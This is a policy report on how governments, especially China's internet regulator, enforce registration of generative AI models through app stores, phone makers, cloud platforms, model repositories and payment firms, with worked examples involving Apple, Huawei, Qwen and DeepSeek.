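# Enforcing AI model registration through app stores, hosting platforms and other distribution channels

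## How AI models reach their users and what registration requires

AI model registration is a duty to tell a public authority about an AI model, or about a service that runs on one. Since August 2023, China has imposed this duty on companies that offer generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to the public. The European Union asks the developers of the most capable models for a related notice. Without enforcement, a company could launch its product without registering. Governments can enforce registration where a model reaches its users. An app store can reject a service that has no registration number, a hosting site can take down an unregistered model, or a regulator can fine the company that supplied it. Governments can also act much earlier, on the chips that developers need for training.

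### Models, weights, services and apps

People use the word "model" for several things, and different rules apply to different ones. Strictly, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training on data. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

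A service is what a company builds around the weights so that other people can use them, such as servers, a chat window, content filters and user accounts. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software use such a service by sending a request over the network and getting the model's answer. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so an app that calls a model this way may contain no AI of its own.

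The Chinese technology company Alibaba offers one of its Qwen models both as downloadable weights and as a hosted service. The weights are on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts models for download, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The same page directs people who do not want to run their own servers to Qwen3.8-Max, a hosted version with extra features, including image input and a longer default context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). People who download the weights get fewer features, but Alibaba cannot switch off their copies.

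### The routes from developer to user

A distribution channel is any route by which a model reaches users outside the company that made it. Qwen is a convenient example because it reached users through most of these channels within a few months.

When training ends, only the developer, in this case Alibaba, holds the weights. Its staff can use the model for research or programming without involving any app store, cloud customer or phone maker.

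A model's first outside users usually reach it through an API or the developer's own website. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and opened it to programmers through Model Studio, its cloud platform, and to office workers through QwenWork, a product in which the model carries out tasks. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, API customers paid by the amount of text they sent and received, while QwenWork was a free public trial in China and a subscription in the United States. Alibaba is the developer, host and seller on both routes, and it can shut out a customer by closing their account. A developer without a cloud business may sell access to its model through another company's cloud, and that company can then close the route too.

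More companies are involved when a model reaches users through an app. Suppose a small firm builds a homework helper that sends each question to Qwen through the API. Alibaba controls the model, the firm controls the app, and the app store controls whether new users can download it. China's internet regulator published its first list of registered app distribution platforms in September 2023, with 26 entries, according to 工商時報's *陸公布首批應用程式平台備案 不見蘋果App Store*. Tencent ran four of them, and Huawei, Baidu and Xiaomi ran two each. The list included Samsung's store but not Apple's App Store.

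When an AI model is built into a phone feature, the device maker controls access to it. According to Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence for users* (2026), Apple is building Qwen into Siri, the writing tools and visual search on iPhones in China, with a public launch due in December 2026 as part of a system update. Users do not download a separate app, and Apple decides which phones and countries get the feature. Users have to opt in, and they must consent before the phone sends a question, document or image to Qwen. Because Qwen handles these requests, the feature still depends on Alibaba's service. Apple's own models work on the same phones, and Alibaba helped Apple train one for the Chinese market, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026).

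The last route is downloading the weights themselves. Qwen put the large Qwen3.8 model on Hugging Face and ModelScope on 12 August, nine days after the API opened. Both sites are model repositories, and ModelScope belongs to Alibaba's cloud business. A repository can refuse to host a file or remove it later, but it cannot control copies that people already have. Whoever runs a copy controls it, subject to Alibaba's licence.

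Developers choose which of these routes to use, and their choice can change from one release to the next. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) described the August release as the first time Alibaba had published the weights of a top-tier "Max" model. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reported that the company released the successor, Qwen4-Max, in November but kept its weights closed. Qwen has since made a much smaller Qwen4 model available for download in its *Collections* on Hugging Face. A regulator that monitors only repositories would therefore find the small model but miss the flagship, and one that monitors only app stores could miss both.

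### What registration asks for

Some registration rules let a company send a notice and proceed without waiting for a reply, while others make it wait for officials to examine the product and give their answer. Either way, the authority learns which company is responsible for the product, and if it publishes its register, other people can check products against it. The trigger also varies, from an offer to the public in China to a property of the model in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and go into many products, meets the law's condition for systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests documents, evaluates models and pursues breaches, but it does not approve each model before release.

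### Filing and launch registration in China

China's rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 2 covers services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It does not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A survey from the law firm Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), accordingly places research and internal use outside the Measures.

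Only public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" have to register. The phrase comes from older Chinese internet rules about places where people air views or organise, such as forums and chat groups. The Measures do not say exactly who "the public" is. 汉坤 (2023), an earlier commentary from Han Kun written soon after the rules came out, discusses the unclear cases. A tool sold only to other businesses may still count if those businesses put it in front of the public, for example as a customer service assistant. A test version may count once enough people are using it. A company that wraps somebody else's model, or calls it through an API, can itself be providing a service to the public, so the homework firm in the example above could not rely on Alibaba's registration alone.

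The CAC has a lighter procedure for that firm. A provider that offers its own model to the public goes through filing (*bei'an*). A provider whose app or feature directly calls an already filed model needs only launch registration (*dengji*). The comparison below combines the rules in 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry department, with the totals in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC's notice of 20 November.

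| | Filing | Launch registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Provider of a public generative AI service with its own model | Provider of a public app or feature that directly calls a filed model |
| Who handles it | The provincial office of the CAC, then the CAC itself | The local office of the CAC |
| Security assessment report | Required | Not required |
| What the provider receives | A filing number | A launch number |
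| Total by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 services | 955 apps or features |

According to the Guangzhou guide, a company starts a filing by contacting the provincial office, which gives it a form. The company then tests its model and prepares the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff followed in labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its additional content moderation, so officials can see what the model produces without it. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the provincial office approves, the filing goes to the CAC for a second review of the documents and the technology. A company that fails this review has to start the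 filing again.

So although the procedure is called "filing", it works much like a licence. (The same guide describes a separate, older algorithm filing, which requires less of a company and can be completed within ten working days after its service starts.) According to the guide, launch registration follows the same steps, up to the national level, but the CAC's notice assigns it to the local offices. The notice is the better authority on this point, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) describes the same division of labour.

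Apple's case suggests how long the heavier procedure can delay a product. The company released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in autumn 2024 but obtained approval in China only in July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026). Officials' review probably caused only part of the delay. Apple also needed a local partner because the Google and OpenAI models it used elsewhere were not available in China, and it reportedly talked to Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent before choosing one. Zhang Yi, the founder of the research firm iiMedia, attributed the delay to the cost of compliance rather than slow development.

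### The number on the product

A company that has launched a generative AI app or feature must show which filed or registered service it uses. The notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) requires the company to display the model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The rule dates from at least April 2025, when China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported it in almost the same terms. The CAC publishes the numbers on its website, so users, rivals and inspectors can look them up, as can app stores, which have their own duty to check.

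IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) found that the Chinese licence records of the iPhone 15 Pro and later models gained three AI model registration numbers on 29 September 2026. Apple's is Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. One of Alibaba's two is ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which consists of Alibaba's home province, the Chinese name of Qwen and what looks like a date in September 2023.

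If those last digits are a date, the number is older than every version of Qwen now in wide use, and it has stayed the same while Alibaba replaced the underlying model several times. A filing number would then identify a service and the company that provides it, but would be little help in determining which model weights the service uses. The Measures require providers to report changes to a filing, but the CAC's notice for September and October records only one such change.

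The number is also narrow because the Chinese system registers where a company offers a service as well as what it offers. Apple's filing of July 2026 named iPhones as the place of use, so Apple had to register the same family of features again for tablets and laptops. Shanghai's internet regulator announced that second registration on 9 November. The iPhone filing was one of seven for AI on phones that the CAC announced together. 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* lists the others, which came from Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and Nubia.

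### Acting on supply or on chips

The Chinese and European rules both apply when a company supplies something. In China, the trigger is an offer to the public. In the EU, it is "placing on the market", the first supply of a product or model for distribution or use there in the course of business. This kind of control kept Apple Intelligence off Chinese iPhones until the paperwork was in order, while Apple continued to develop the features and customers in other countries had them for about two years.

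Hardware controls apply before a model is trained. A government may require a licence to export advanced chips, or a report from any company that plans a very large training run. It can do so because the chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Such measures can slow or prevent a model's development, and they can affect developers that Article 2 of the Interim Measures does not cover because they never offer their models to the public. But an official who licenses a shipment of chips has no finished product to examine, whereas the official in Guangzhou with two test accounts can ask the model the questions that its users will ask.

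## Choosing which intermediaries must check

A government that wants AI services registered can start by punishing companies that fail to register. This works better on a company with an office, a bank account and a reputation in the country than on a two-person studio abroad that relaunches its chatbot under a new name every few months. The government can then require registration checks by a business the studio depends on, such as the app store that lists the chatbot or the cloud platform that runs its model. Legal scholars call such a business a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers differ a good deal in what they can see, what they can stop and how easily a provider can do without them.

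### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He had accountants and lawyers in mind. An accountant, for example, can halt a fraudulent share sale by refusing to sign the company's accounts.

Kraakman set four conditions for such a duty, which Zittrain later applied to internet companies in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006). First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer must have failed to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must not already have enough reason of its own to stop it. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other routes the wrongdoer has. Fourth, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect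 misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the provider, since a fine may be enough for a large domestic company but useless against an anonymous one. How serious a violation is can also be disputed, because the provider of an unregistered recipe assistant breaks the same rule as the provider of an unregistered model that gives dangerous advice. Zittrain notes that lawmakers sometimes respond to minor, "parking ticket" wrongs by changing the rule instead of enforcing it harder, and a government could likewise exempt low-risk services from registration.

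App stores probably meet the second condition. A store has commercial reasons to keep out malware, which drives customers away. But a missing registration number does no visible harm to customers, and a popular chatbot brings in business whether or not it has one.

Whether the fourth condition is met depends on what the gatekeeper has to check. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. An app store that compares a filing number with the CAC's published list acts as a bouncer, and software could do most of the checking. Judging whether a chatbot's answers are safe, or whether the app still uses the model it names, is a chaperone's job. Accountants can do that kind of work because they have long relationships with a limited number of clients, but a large app store has no such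 relationship with most of its developers.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because most AI products can reach users by more than one route.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, but Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objected that this tradition concentrates on misconduct and pays little attention to the rights of people who have to go through a gatekeeper. Her objection applies to chatbots, which people use to find information and to write. If a store wrongly refuses one, the developer loses a market and users lose a means of expression. The store is also not accountable to the public as an official would be. A regulator could meet part of the objection by requiring stores to give reasons and hear appeals, though this would make checking more expensive.

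### What each intermediary can see and stop

The table applies the third and fourth conditions to six kinds of intermediary. A VPN (virtual private network) hides the user's destination from the local network by using an encrypted connection through another computer, often in another country.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | How to bypass it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
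| App store | The developer's account, the submitted app and any registration number, but not the model on the provider's server | New downloads and updates through that store | Easily: a website, another store or, on some phones, direct installation | Low for a number, high for testing answers |
| Phone maker | The models and partners behind its built-in features | Those features, and on some phones the installation of other apps | Easily for a similar service, through a browser; hard for the built-in feature itself | Low, because it has few partners |
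| Cloud or API platform | The customer's account and volume of use, and the content of requests if it inspects them | The customer's access to computing power or to a hosted model | With some work: another platform, or downloaded weights on private servers | Moderate for identity, high for content |
| Model repository | The files and the uploader's description, but little of what the model will produce | New downloads from that site | Easily: another site, file sharing or an existing copy | Low for a number, high for examining a model |
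| Payment firm | The seller's account, its line of business and the amounts paid | Card sales and subscriptions | Hard for a paid service that needs cards; no obstacle to a free one | Low once somebody has identified the seller |
| Network operator | The address a user connects to, but usually not the encrypted content | Connections to a blocked address | Easily: a VPN, a new address or a model on the user's own device | Low for a short list, higher if innocent sites share an address |

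Phone makers come closest to meeting the third condition, but only for the features they build in. A user in China who wants Qwen inside Siri has to get it from Apple, but can open another chatbot in a browser. A duty on Apple would therefore cover the built-in feature but not most other AI services.

Cloud platforms can cover more services because many apps rent their computing power or their model from one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make these platforms identify their customers and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. The proposals first focused on training, where a platform deals with a few large customers who rent many machines for a long time. A platform that serves finished models receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs, and inspecting each one would intrude on users' privacy. For registration, the platform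 could instead ask business customers, when they open an account, which public product they plan to run.

Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models while they are running. The technology needed for fifteen of them was already in commercial use. But the ratings assumed that a cooperative company ran the model and that users had low to medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

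Model repositories host files but often cannot tell what the models can do. Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that a site may not see the training data, and that a model's ability to produce illegal material may become apparent only after people have started using it. They found that Civitai, a site for image-generation models, seemed to send models for manual approval only when the uploader had tagged them as showing a real person or a minor. An uploader who wanted to avoid review could leave the tag off. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees at the time. A missing registration number is easier to spot than a hidden capability, but a repository would still have to decide which uploads needed a number, including whether altered copies of other people's models did.

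Splitting the checks among several intermediaries can also leave gaps in enforcement. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on American securities law, traces such gaps to the way companies divide checking among several professional firms, and suggests reforms that would compel those firms to cooperate. The homework helper from the previous section could go undetected for a similar reason. The app store can see that the helper displays Qwen's filing number, but not which model answers the questions. Alibaba can see only the requests that reach Qwen, so it would miss any questions that the firm behind the helper sends to another model. If the store asked Alibaba to confirm that the firm is a customer, it would catch a firm that had simply copied the number, but not one that sent Qwen only some of its questions.

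A duty on Alibaba to supervise the firms that use its API would have precedents. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2019) points out that governments already require very large companies to police other businesses. Facebook, for example, has to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards.

### Three forms of duty

After choosing an intermediary, the regulator has to decide when the intermediary's duty begins. It can require a check before listing, require removal after a complaint, or charge the intermediary for every violation it lets through.

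China uses the first form for app stores, which must check an AI app's registration before listing it. This can stop an unregistered product before anyone downloads it. The store pays to check every submission, most of which may be lawful, but the cost per app is small if it only looks up a registration number. Deciding which apps need a number is harder, because the Chinese duty covers only some public services. A cautious store may demand a number from any app that mentions AI in its description, and so block exempt apps. This hurts small developers most, because they have less money to live on while they wait and no compliance staff to argue their case.

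Removal on notice is less work for the intermediary, because it can wait for a complaint. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes two well-known versions. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 spares online services from upfront liability but requires them to act quickly when a copyright owner asks them to remove infringing material. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 also gave hosts a safe harbour, and barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

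Copyright owners have a financial reason to look for illegal copies, but an unregistered chatbot may have no obvious victim, so the regulator would have to do most of the searching or rely on tips from registered competitors. If stores act only on complaints, small developers can launch without waiting, but they are exposed to false complaints because a store that earns almost nothing from an app has little reason to defend it. Removal also comes late, when users may already have downloaded the model. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, Gorwa and Veale found a user who had spent an hour downloading favourite models in case the site removed them.

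Two American defamation cases show how liability can discourage checking. According to Zittrain, a court in 1991 treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that it carries defamatory material. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper, with a stricter duty, because Prodigy screened users' messages. Screening had therefore increased Prodigy's legal risk, and the court acknowledged that the company might choose to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute the following year. A registration law that punished stores for what they knew, without protecting those that checked in good faith, would discourage checking in the same way.

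Under the third form, strict liability, the intermediary pays whenever it carries an unregistered product, even if it was careful. The regulator does not have to prescribe a method of checking, and the intermediary has a reason to find a cheap one that works. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability would make online gatekeepers block too much.

A flat fine on stores that list unregistered apps pushes out small developers while barely affecting the most popular products. Suppose a store expects to earn a profit *m* from an app, the fine for an unregistered app is *F*, and the store estimates a probability *p* that the app is unregistered. The store gains from listing the app only if *m* is greater than *p* × *F*. With a fine of $50,000 and an expected profit of $200, it should refuse the app once the probability exceeds 0.4%. If the expected profit is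 $200,000, the store gains from listing the app even if it is certain to pay the fine. A per-user penalty, which one American law imposes on app stores, puts more pressure on stores over popular apps.

Regulators can combine these duties. Krebs on Security (2012) described how card networks handled complaints about illegal online sales. The network notified the seller's bank and warned it of possible fines. The bank investigated and could contest the complaint. Otherwise, it had to prevent further sales of that kind or face escalating fines. Banks did not have to pay for a first mistake they could not have known about.

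### A choke point in the spam trade

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) measured how much control those banks had. The researchers wanted to find which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails. Their software visited the sites, grouped similar pages and linked them to 45 sales programmes that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. The team then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76, and the payment records identified the banks that collected money for the sellers.

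Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Levchenko and colleagues weighted this figure by spam volume, so it does not measure the share of sales. They did not buy from every site, but assumed that a programme used the same bank across its sites. Their purchases supported this assumption with only two exceptions.

The banks were important partly because they were hard to replace. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one company having registered almost 40% of the advertised names, but a seller could buy a new name for less than a dollar and move to another registrar. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks and involved checks by several companies. During four more months of purchases, several programmes changed banks, but the researchers saw only one bank that had not already appeared in the study.

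In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) examined what happened when brand owners complained to the card networks. They tried to buy again from programmes whose merchant accounts had stopped taking payments. Where there had been a complaint, the next purchase went through a new bank in 69% of cases and no later purchase succeeded in 21%. Without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. Complaints drove sellers to new banks, but the difference in failed sales was small.

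Persistence seems to have mattered more. For pirated software, purchases stopped working at 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. McCoy and colleagues credit a manufacturer that pursued every software programme and each new account the programmes opened. For medicines, where the campaign was less thorough, the failure rate was no higher after complaints. Some drug sellers started asking customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away real buyers. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment processors that tried to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

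The result may not carry over to AI, because many AI products do not require payment from each user. QwenWork launched in China as a free public trial, and anyone with suitable computers can download Qwen's published weights without paying. Blocking card payments could hurt a paid chatbot or a model site that charges its users, but it would not stop a hobbyist who shares weights for free.

The spam sellers were also in a trade that few banks would accept, but an AI company may be lawful at home and have its choice of banks, even if it has not registered in every country where people use its product. However, the card networks' rules, as Krebs on Security described them, forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. A regulator could try to use those rules against paid subscriptions, but it would first have to persuade the networks that a missing registration makes the sale illegal.

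For AI, the cost and delay of replacing an intermediary are a better guide to which ones must check registration than the number of companies in a market. A chatbot removed from an app store may already have a website, so its provider can redirect users the same day. If the provider loses access to a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, it has to choose another model, test it and perhaps rebuild part of the product. If it instead runs its own copy of downloaded weights, it can carry on as before.

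## How China's app stores check a filing before they list an AI app

Three sets of Chinese rules now require app stores to check AI apps, but the 2023 Interim Measures, which govern filing for generative AI, do not.

### The three duties

The oldest duty to check filings comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the CAC issued with the ministries for industry and public security in November 2022. Article 13 requires app stores and other platforms that distribute apps to review apps before offering them and to check the "security assessments, filings, and other such situations" of deep synthesis services, according to the English translation archived as AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). A store that finds a violation must promptly refuse to list the app, issue a warning, suspend the service or remove the app.

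Article 23 defines "deep synthesis" as the use of generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and its examples include question-and-answer dialogue. Chatbots and writing assistants are therefore deep synthesis services, even though the term sounds like it refers to faked videos and several articles do deal with faces and voices.

The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, seven months before the Interim Measures, so stores had to check chatbots before China had rules specifically for generative AI. At first they could check only for the older algorithm filing. The phrase "other such situations" is broad enough to cover the newer filing too, and Apple now accepts either.

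The Interim Measures themselves put no duty on app stores. Article 17 of the text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) makes providers responsible for assessment and filing. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through an API, so a store that only lists other companies' apps is not a provider. For services offered from abroad, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures", which would include blocking, but it does not mention stores.

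The second duty took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 7 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires stores to ask every developer whether an app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the materials that show how the app labels that content. The article does not mention filings. It helps with registration mainly because stores no longer have to guess from an app's name or description whether it uses AI.

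Since 15 July 2026, stores have had a third duty, which covers apps such as AI companions that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Article 25 of the rules on human-like AI services (Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026) has almost the same structure as the 2022 duty. The store must check the safety assessment and the filing, and must refuse, warn, suspend or remove an app that violates the rules.

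This duty is hard to apply, partly because the rules cover customer service, office assistants and education only where they involve continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper with a cartoon tutor who asks how the child's day went might or might not be covered, and a reviewer who tries it for ten minutes may not see enough to decide. The provider must also submit a new assessment when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, which a store would miss if it checked the papers only at listing.

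| Rules | In force from | What a store must check | Whom the penalty clause covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 13 | 10 January 2023 | Security assessment and filing | Providers and their technical supporters |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Nothing | Providers |
| Labelling measures, Article 7 | 1 September 2025 | Whether the app generates content with AI, and its labelling materials | Anyone who violates the measures |
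| Rules on human-like AI, Article 25 | 15 July 2026 | Safety assessment and filing | Providers |

### What a careless store risks

None of these rules sets a fine for a store that lists an unfiled app. The penalties in Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply to providers of deep synthesis services and the companies that supply their technology. The fines in the human-like AI rules also apply to providers. Article 13 of the labelling measures covers any violation, so it could apply to a store, but it leaves the punishment to other laws and regulations.

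A store therefore cannot weigh an expected profit against a known fine, as it did in the previous section. It has to guess how regulators would react, which probably makes a large company more cautious. Apple, for example, has more at stake in China than its commission on chatbot subscriptions. It also sells phones there, and until July 2026 it was waiting for the CAC to accept a filing of its own.

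### The removals of 2023

Apple first took large-scale action against unlicensed AI apps on 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. Using data from the analytics firm Qimai, Shen reports in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* that Apple removed more than a hundred apps with ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store that day. The law firm Han Kun put the number at nearly 100 and the date at 31 July. One of the apps, ChatGAi Plus, ranked ninth on the store's chart of paid apps on the day it was removed.

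Apple told developers that it was removing the apps "because they include content that is illegal in China". In the letter, which Gizmodo quoted from a screenshot posted by the makers of the removed app OpenCat, Apple referred to tighter rules on deep synthesis and generative AI. In the Chinese version that Han Kun quoted, Apple said that its review had linked the app to ChatGPT and that the app lacked the permits to operate in China. Apple advised the developer to consult a professional about the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

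The generative AI rules were not yet in force, so the legal basis was the duty of January 2023. Apple was also removing apps it had already listed, some of them popular, so the check that Article 13 requires before listing had either not happened or not worked. It was also unclear which permit developers needed. Apple told them in its letter to get a licence from the industry ministry, whereas companies now file generative AI services with the CAC.

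Apple soon restored at least one of the apps it had removed. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, had launched with much publicity on 29 June. It disappeared with the others on Tuesday and was back by Wednesday morning, after iFlytek told investors that the app had been updated. A day is too short for the government review described in the first section, so Apple probably accepted a change to the app or a document that iFlytek already had. A small studio whose app depended on ChatGPT could not fix the problem as quickly.

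Within weeks, the industry ministry also required filing for mobile apps in general, whether or not they used AI. Huawei still tells developers at the top of its instructions that an app without the filing may not provide internet information services in mainland China. MacRumors' *Apple Adopts Tighter Chinese App Store Rules, Closing Foreign App Loophole* (2023) reported that Apple had adopted the rule by early October. MacRumors expected most foreign developers not to register, because registration would bring duties on data transfer and censorship. It expected that Apple would then have to remove their apps or face legal sanctions.

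An AI app may now need two or more filings with different authorities. The general app filing identifies the app and its operator but contains no information about the model, so a chatbot can have a valid app filing and still lack the AI filing that Article 13 requires the store to check.

### Huawei's document list

Huawei's store, AppGallery, handles the AI filing as one more professional licence. Its instructions list the papers required from securities brokers, pharmacies, map services and many other trades, and generative AI has its own entry. According to Huawei, the developer of an AI app must provide:

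- evidence of how the app labels AI content, either screenshots or, if users can export files, a signed statement about the labels in those files
- a screenshot of the result from the CAC's algorithm filing system
- a security assessment report
- a screenshot from the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, a government site, showing that the assessment has passed.

The developer of an app that uses another company's technology can submit that company's algorithm filing with a cooperation agreement. The agreement should give the algorithm's name or registration number. The developer of a human-like service must also submit the algorithm filing and security assessment that the provincial office of the CAC requires for such services.

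The list includes an algorithm filing but has no separate entry for the generative AI filing described in the first section. The law gives developers ten working days after launch to make the lighter algorithm filing, but Huawei wants to see the result before the app goes on sale. A developer who plans to launch through AppGallery therefore cannot use those ten days, although one who launches on a website first still can.

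Although companies can share a filing, a developer cannot authorise anyone else to use its security assessment report. Huawei explains in a separate set of answers for developers that the service name in the report must match the app's name and the company name must match the developer's. A developer may carry out the assessment itself, with its own employee in charge, so without the government's "passed" or "approved" on the screenshot, the store would be relying on the developer's opinion of its own product.

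It is harder to tell how thoroughly Huawei verifies these papers. According to its app store's annual security and privacy report, *华为应用市场2023年度安全隐私报告*, Huawei completed more than a million reviews of apps submitted for listing in 2023. It had a dedicated team for licences and connected its system to government platforms to check whether certificates were genuine. Employees then rechecked the software's results. Such a system could easily handle AI filings, because the CAC's register is public. But the report does not mention AI filings, and the special reviews it describes dealt with malware, advertising, copycat apps, children and privacy.

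Huawei tells developers in its answers on app review that reviews generally take three to five working days. That is enough time to compare names and numbers and try the app's main functions, but it would be very little for the kind of safety testing that provincial officials do with the special test accounts described in the first section.

### Apple's declarations of November 2026

For more than three years after the removals, Apple did not require developers to fill in a separate AI form for China. On 16 November 2026, it added two compulsory entries to App Store Connect, the website through which developers submit their apps. ITHome's *苹果中国区 App Store 开发者平台新增 AIGC 合规入口* (2026) reported the change the next day, after developers found that they could not submit a new version without answering. Apple's 2026 review guidelines already had a section on generative AI, so ITHome thought the company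 had begun to enforce an existing rule.

The first entry concerns AI generation, and the second concerns features that need a security assessment, such as distributing AI-generated content or end-to-end encrypted messaging. According to Apple's *View China mainland compliance information*, every app in the mainland Chinese store must complete both, even if it has no AI features. New apps must pass verification before they can appear in the store. Existing apps have until 31 January 2027, eleven weeks after the change, to complete the declarations and have them verified.

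A developer who answers yes on AI generation must give the approved filing number and registered name of a large language model or an algorithm. If the technology belongs to another company, the developer must also upload that company's authorisation. A developer who answers yes to the second entry must provide a screenshot and a report similar to those Huawei requires, and the report must carry the company's official seal.

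Apple cites the labelling measures as the basis for the AI declaration. They account for the question itself, but the demand for a filing number fits Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions better. ITHome traces the declaration to the Interim Measures. Apple seems to have combined duties from several rules in one form, which is convenient for developers but makes it hard to tell which rule a rejected app has broken. Article 7 of the labelling measures requires stores to check labelling materials, yet Apple's help page does not list screenshots of AI labels among the documents to upload, as Huawei's list does.

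Apple checks an app's compliance papers separately from the app. If the app passes Apple's ordinary review but the papers fail, Apple keeps it out of the Chinese store and releases it in the other countries the developer has chosen. The developer can correct the information, but Apple checks it again only when the developer submits the next version of the app. A mistyped filing number could therefore put a small company through another round of review.

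Eleven weeks may be enough for a developer who only needs to get an authorisation from a large Chinese AI company, but it could be too short for one who runs their own model and still has to go through a full filing. Some existing apps will probably lose their AI features or their Chinese listing in February even though their developers have applied.

### An app that calls DeepSeek Chat

Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to list a trip-planning app in Apple's Chinese store. The app sends each request to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, through its API and shows the answer to the user. The company has not altered the model.

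It begins with the CAC's public register. The register can be searched by the name of the filed service, the name of the company or the filing number. Sabio (2026), in *Apple Adds AI and Security Assessment Declarations for Apps in China*, gives the entry it would find. Sabio writes for AppInChina, a firm that sells help with filings, but the details are easy to check against the register:

| Item in the register | Entry |
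|---|---|
| Registered name | 求索对话DeepSeek Chat |
| Filing number | Beijing-DeepseekChat-202404280016 |
| Company that holds the filing | 北京深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司 |

The travel company then opens the compliance page for its app in App Store Connect. It answers that the app offers AI generation in mainland China, selects "Large Language Model" and copies in the registered name and number. Writing "DeepSeek" instead of the full name, with its four Chinese characters, could make the entry fail. The company also states that the technology belongs to someone else.

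Next, the travel company needs a document from DeepSeek. Apple accepts different formats, because AI companies issue different ones, but the document must give the model's registered name and filing number and identify the travel company as the authorised party. The name of the company granting permission must match the owner's name in the CAC's register. ITHome reported that developers need a cooperation agreement with both companies' seals.

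The matching name matters because many apps do not buy DeepSeek's models from DeepSeek. A cloud company can download the published weights, run them on its own servers and sell access. If the travel company had signed up with one, its contract would name the cloud company and would not match the register entry for DeepSeek Chat. It would then have to get a document from DeepSeek or rely on a filing held by the cloud company. A developer that ran the downloaded weights itself would have the general licence that comes with the files, but no letter naming it as an authorised user.

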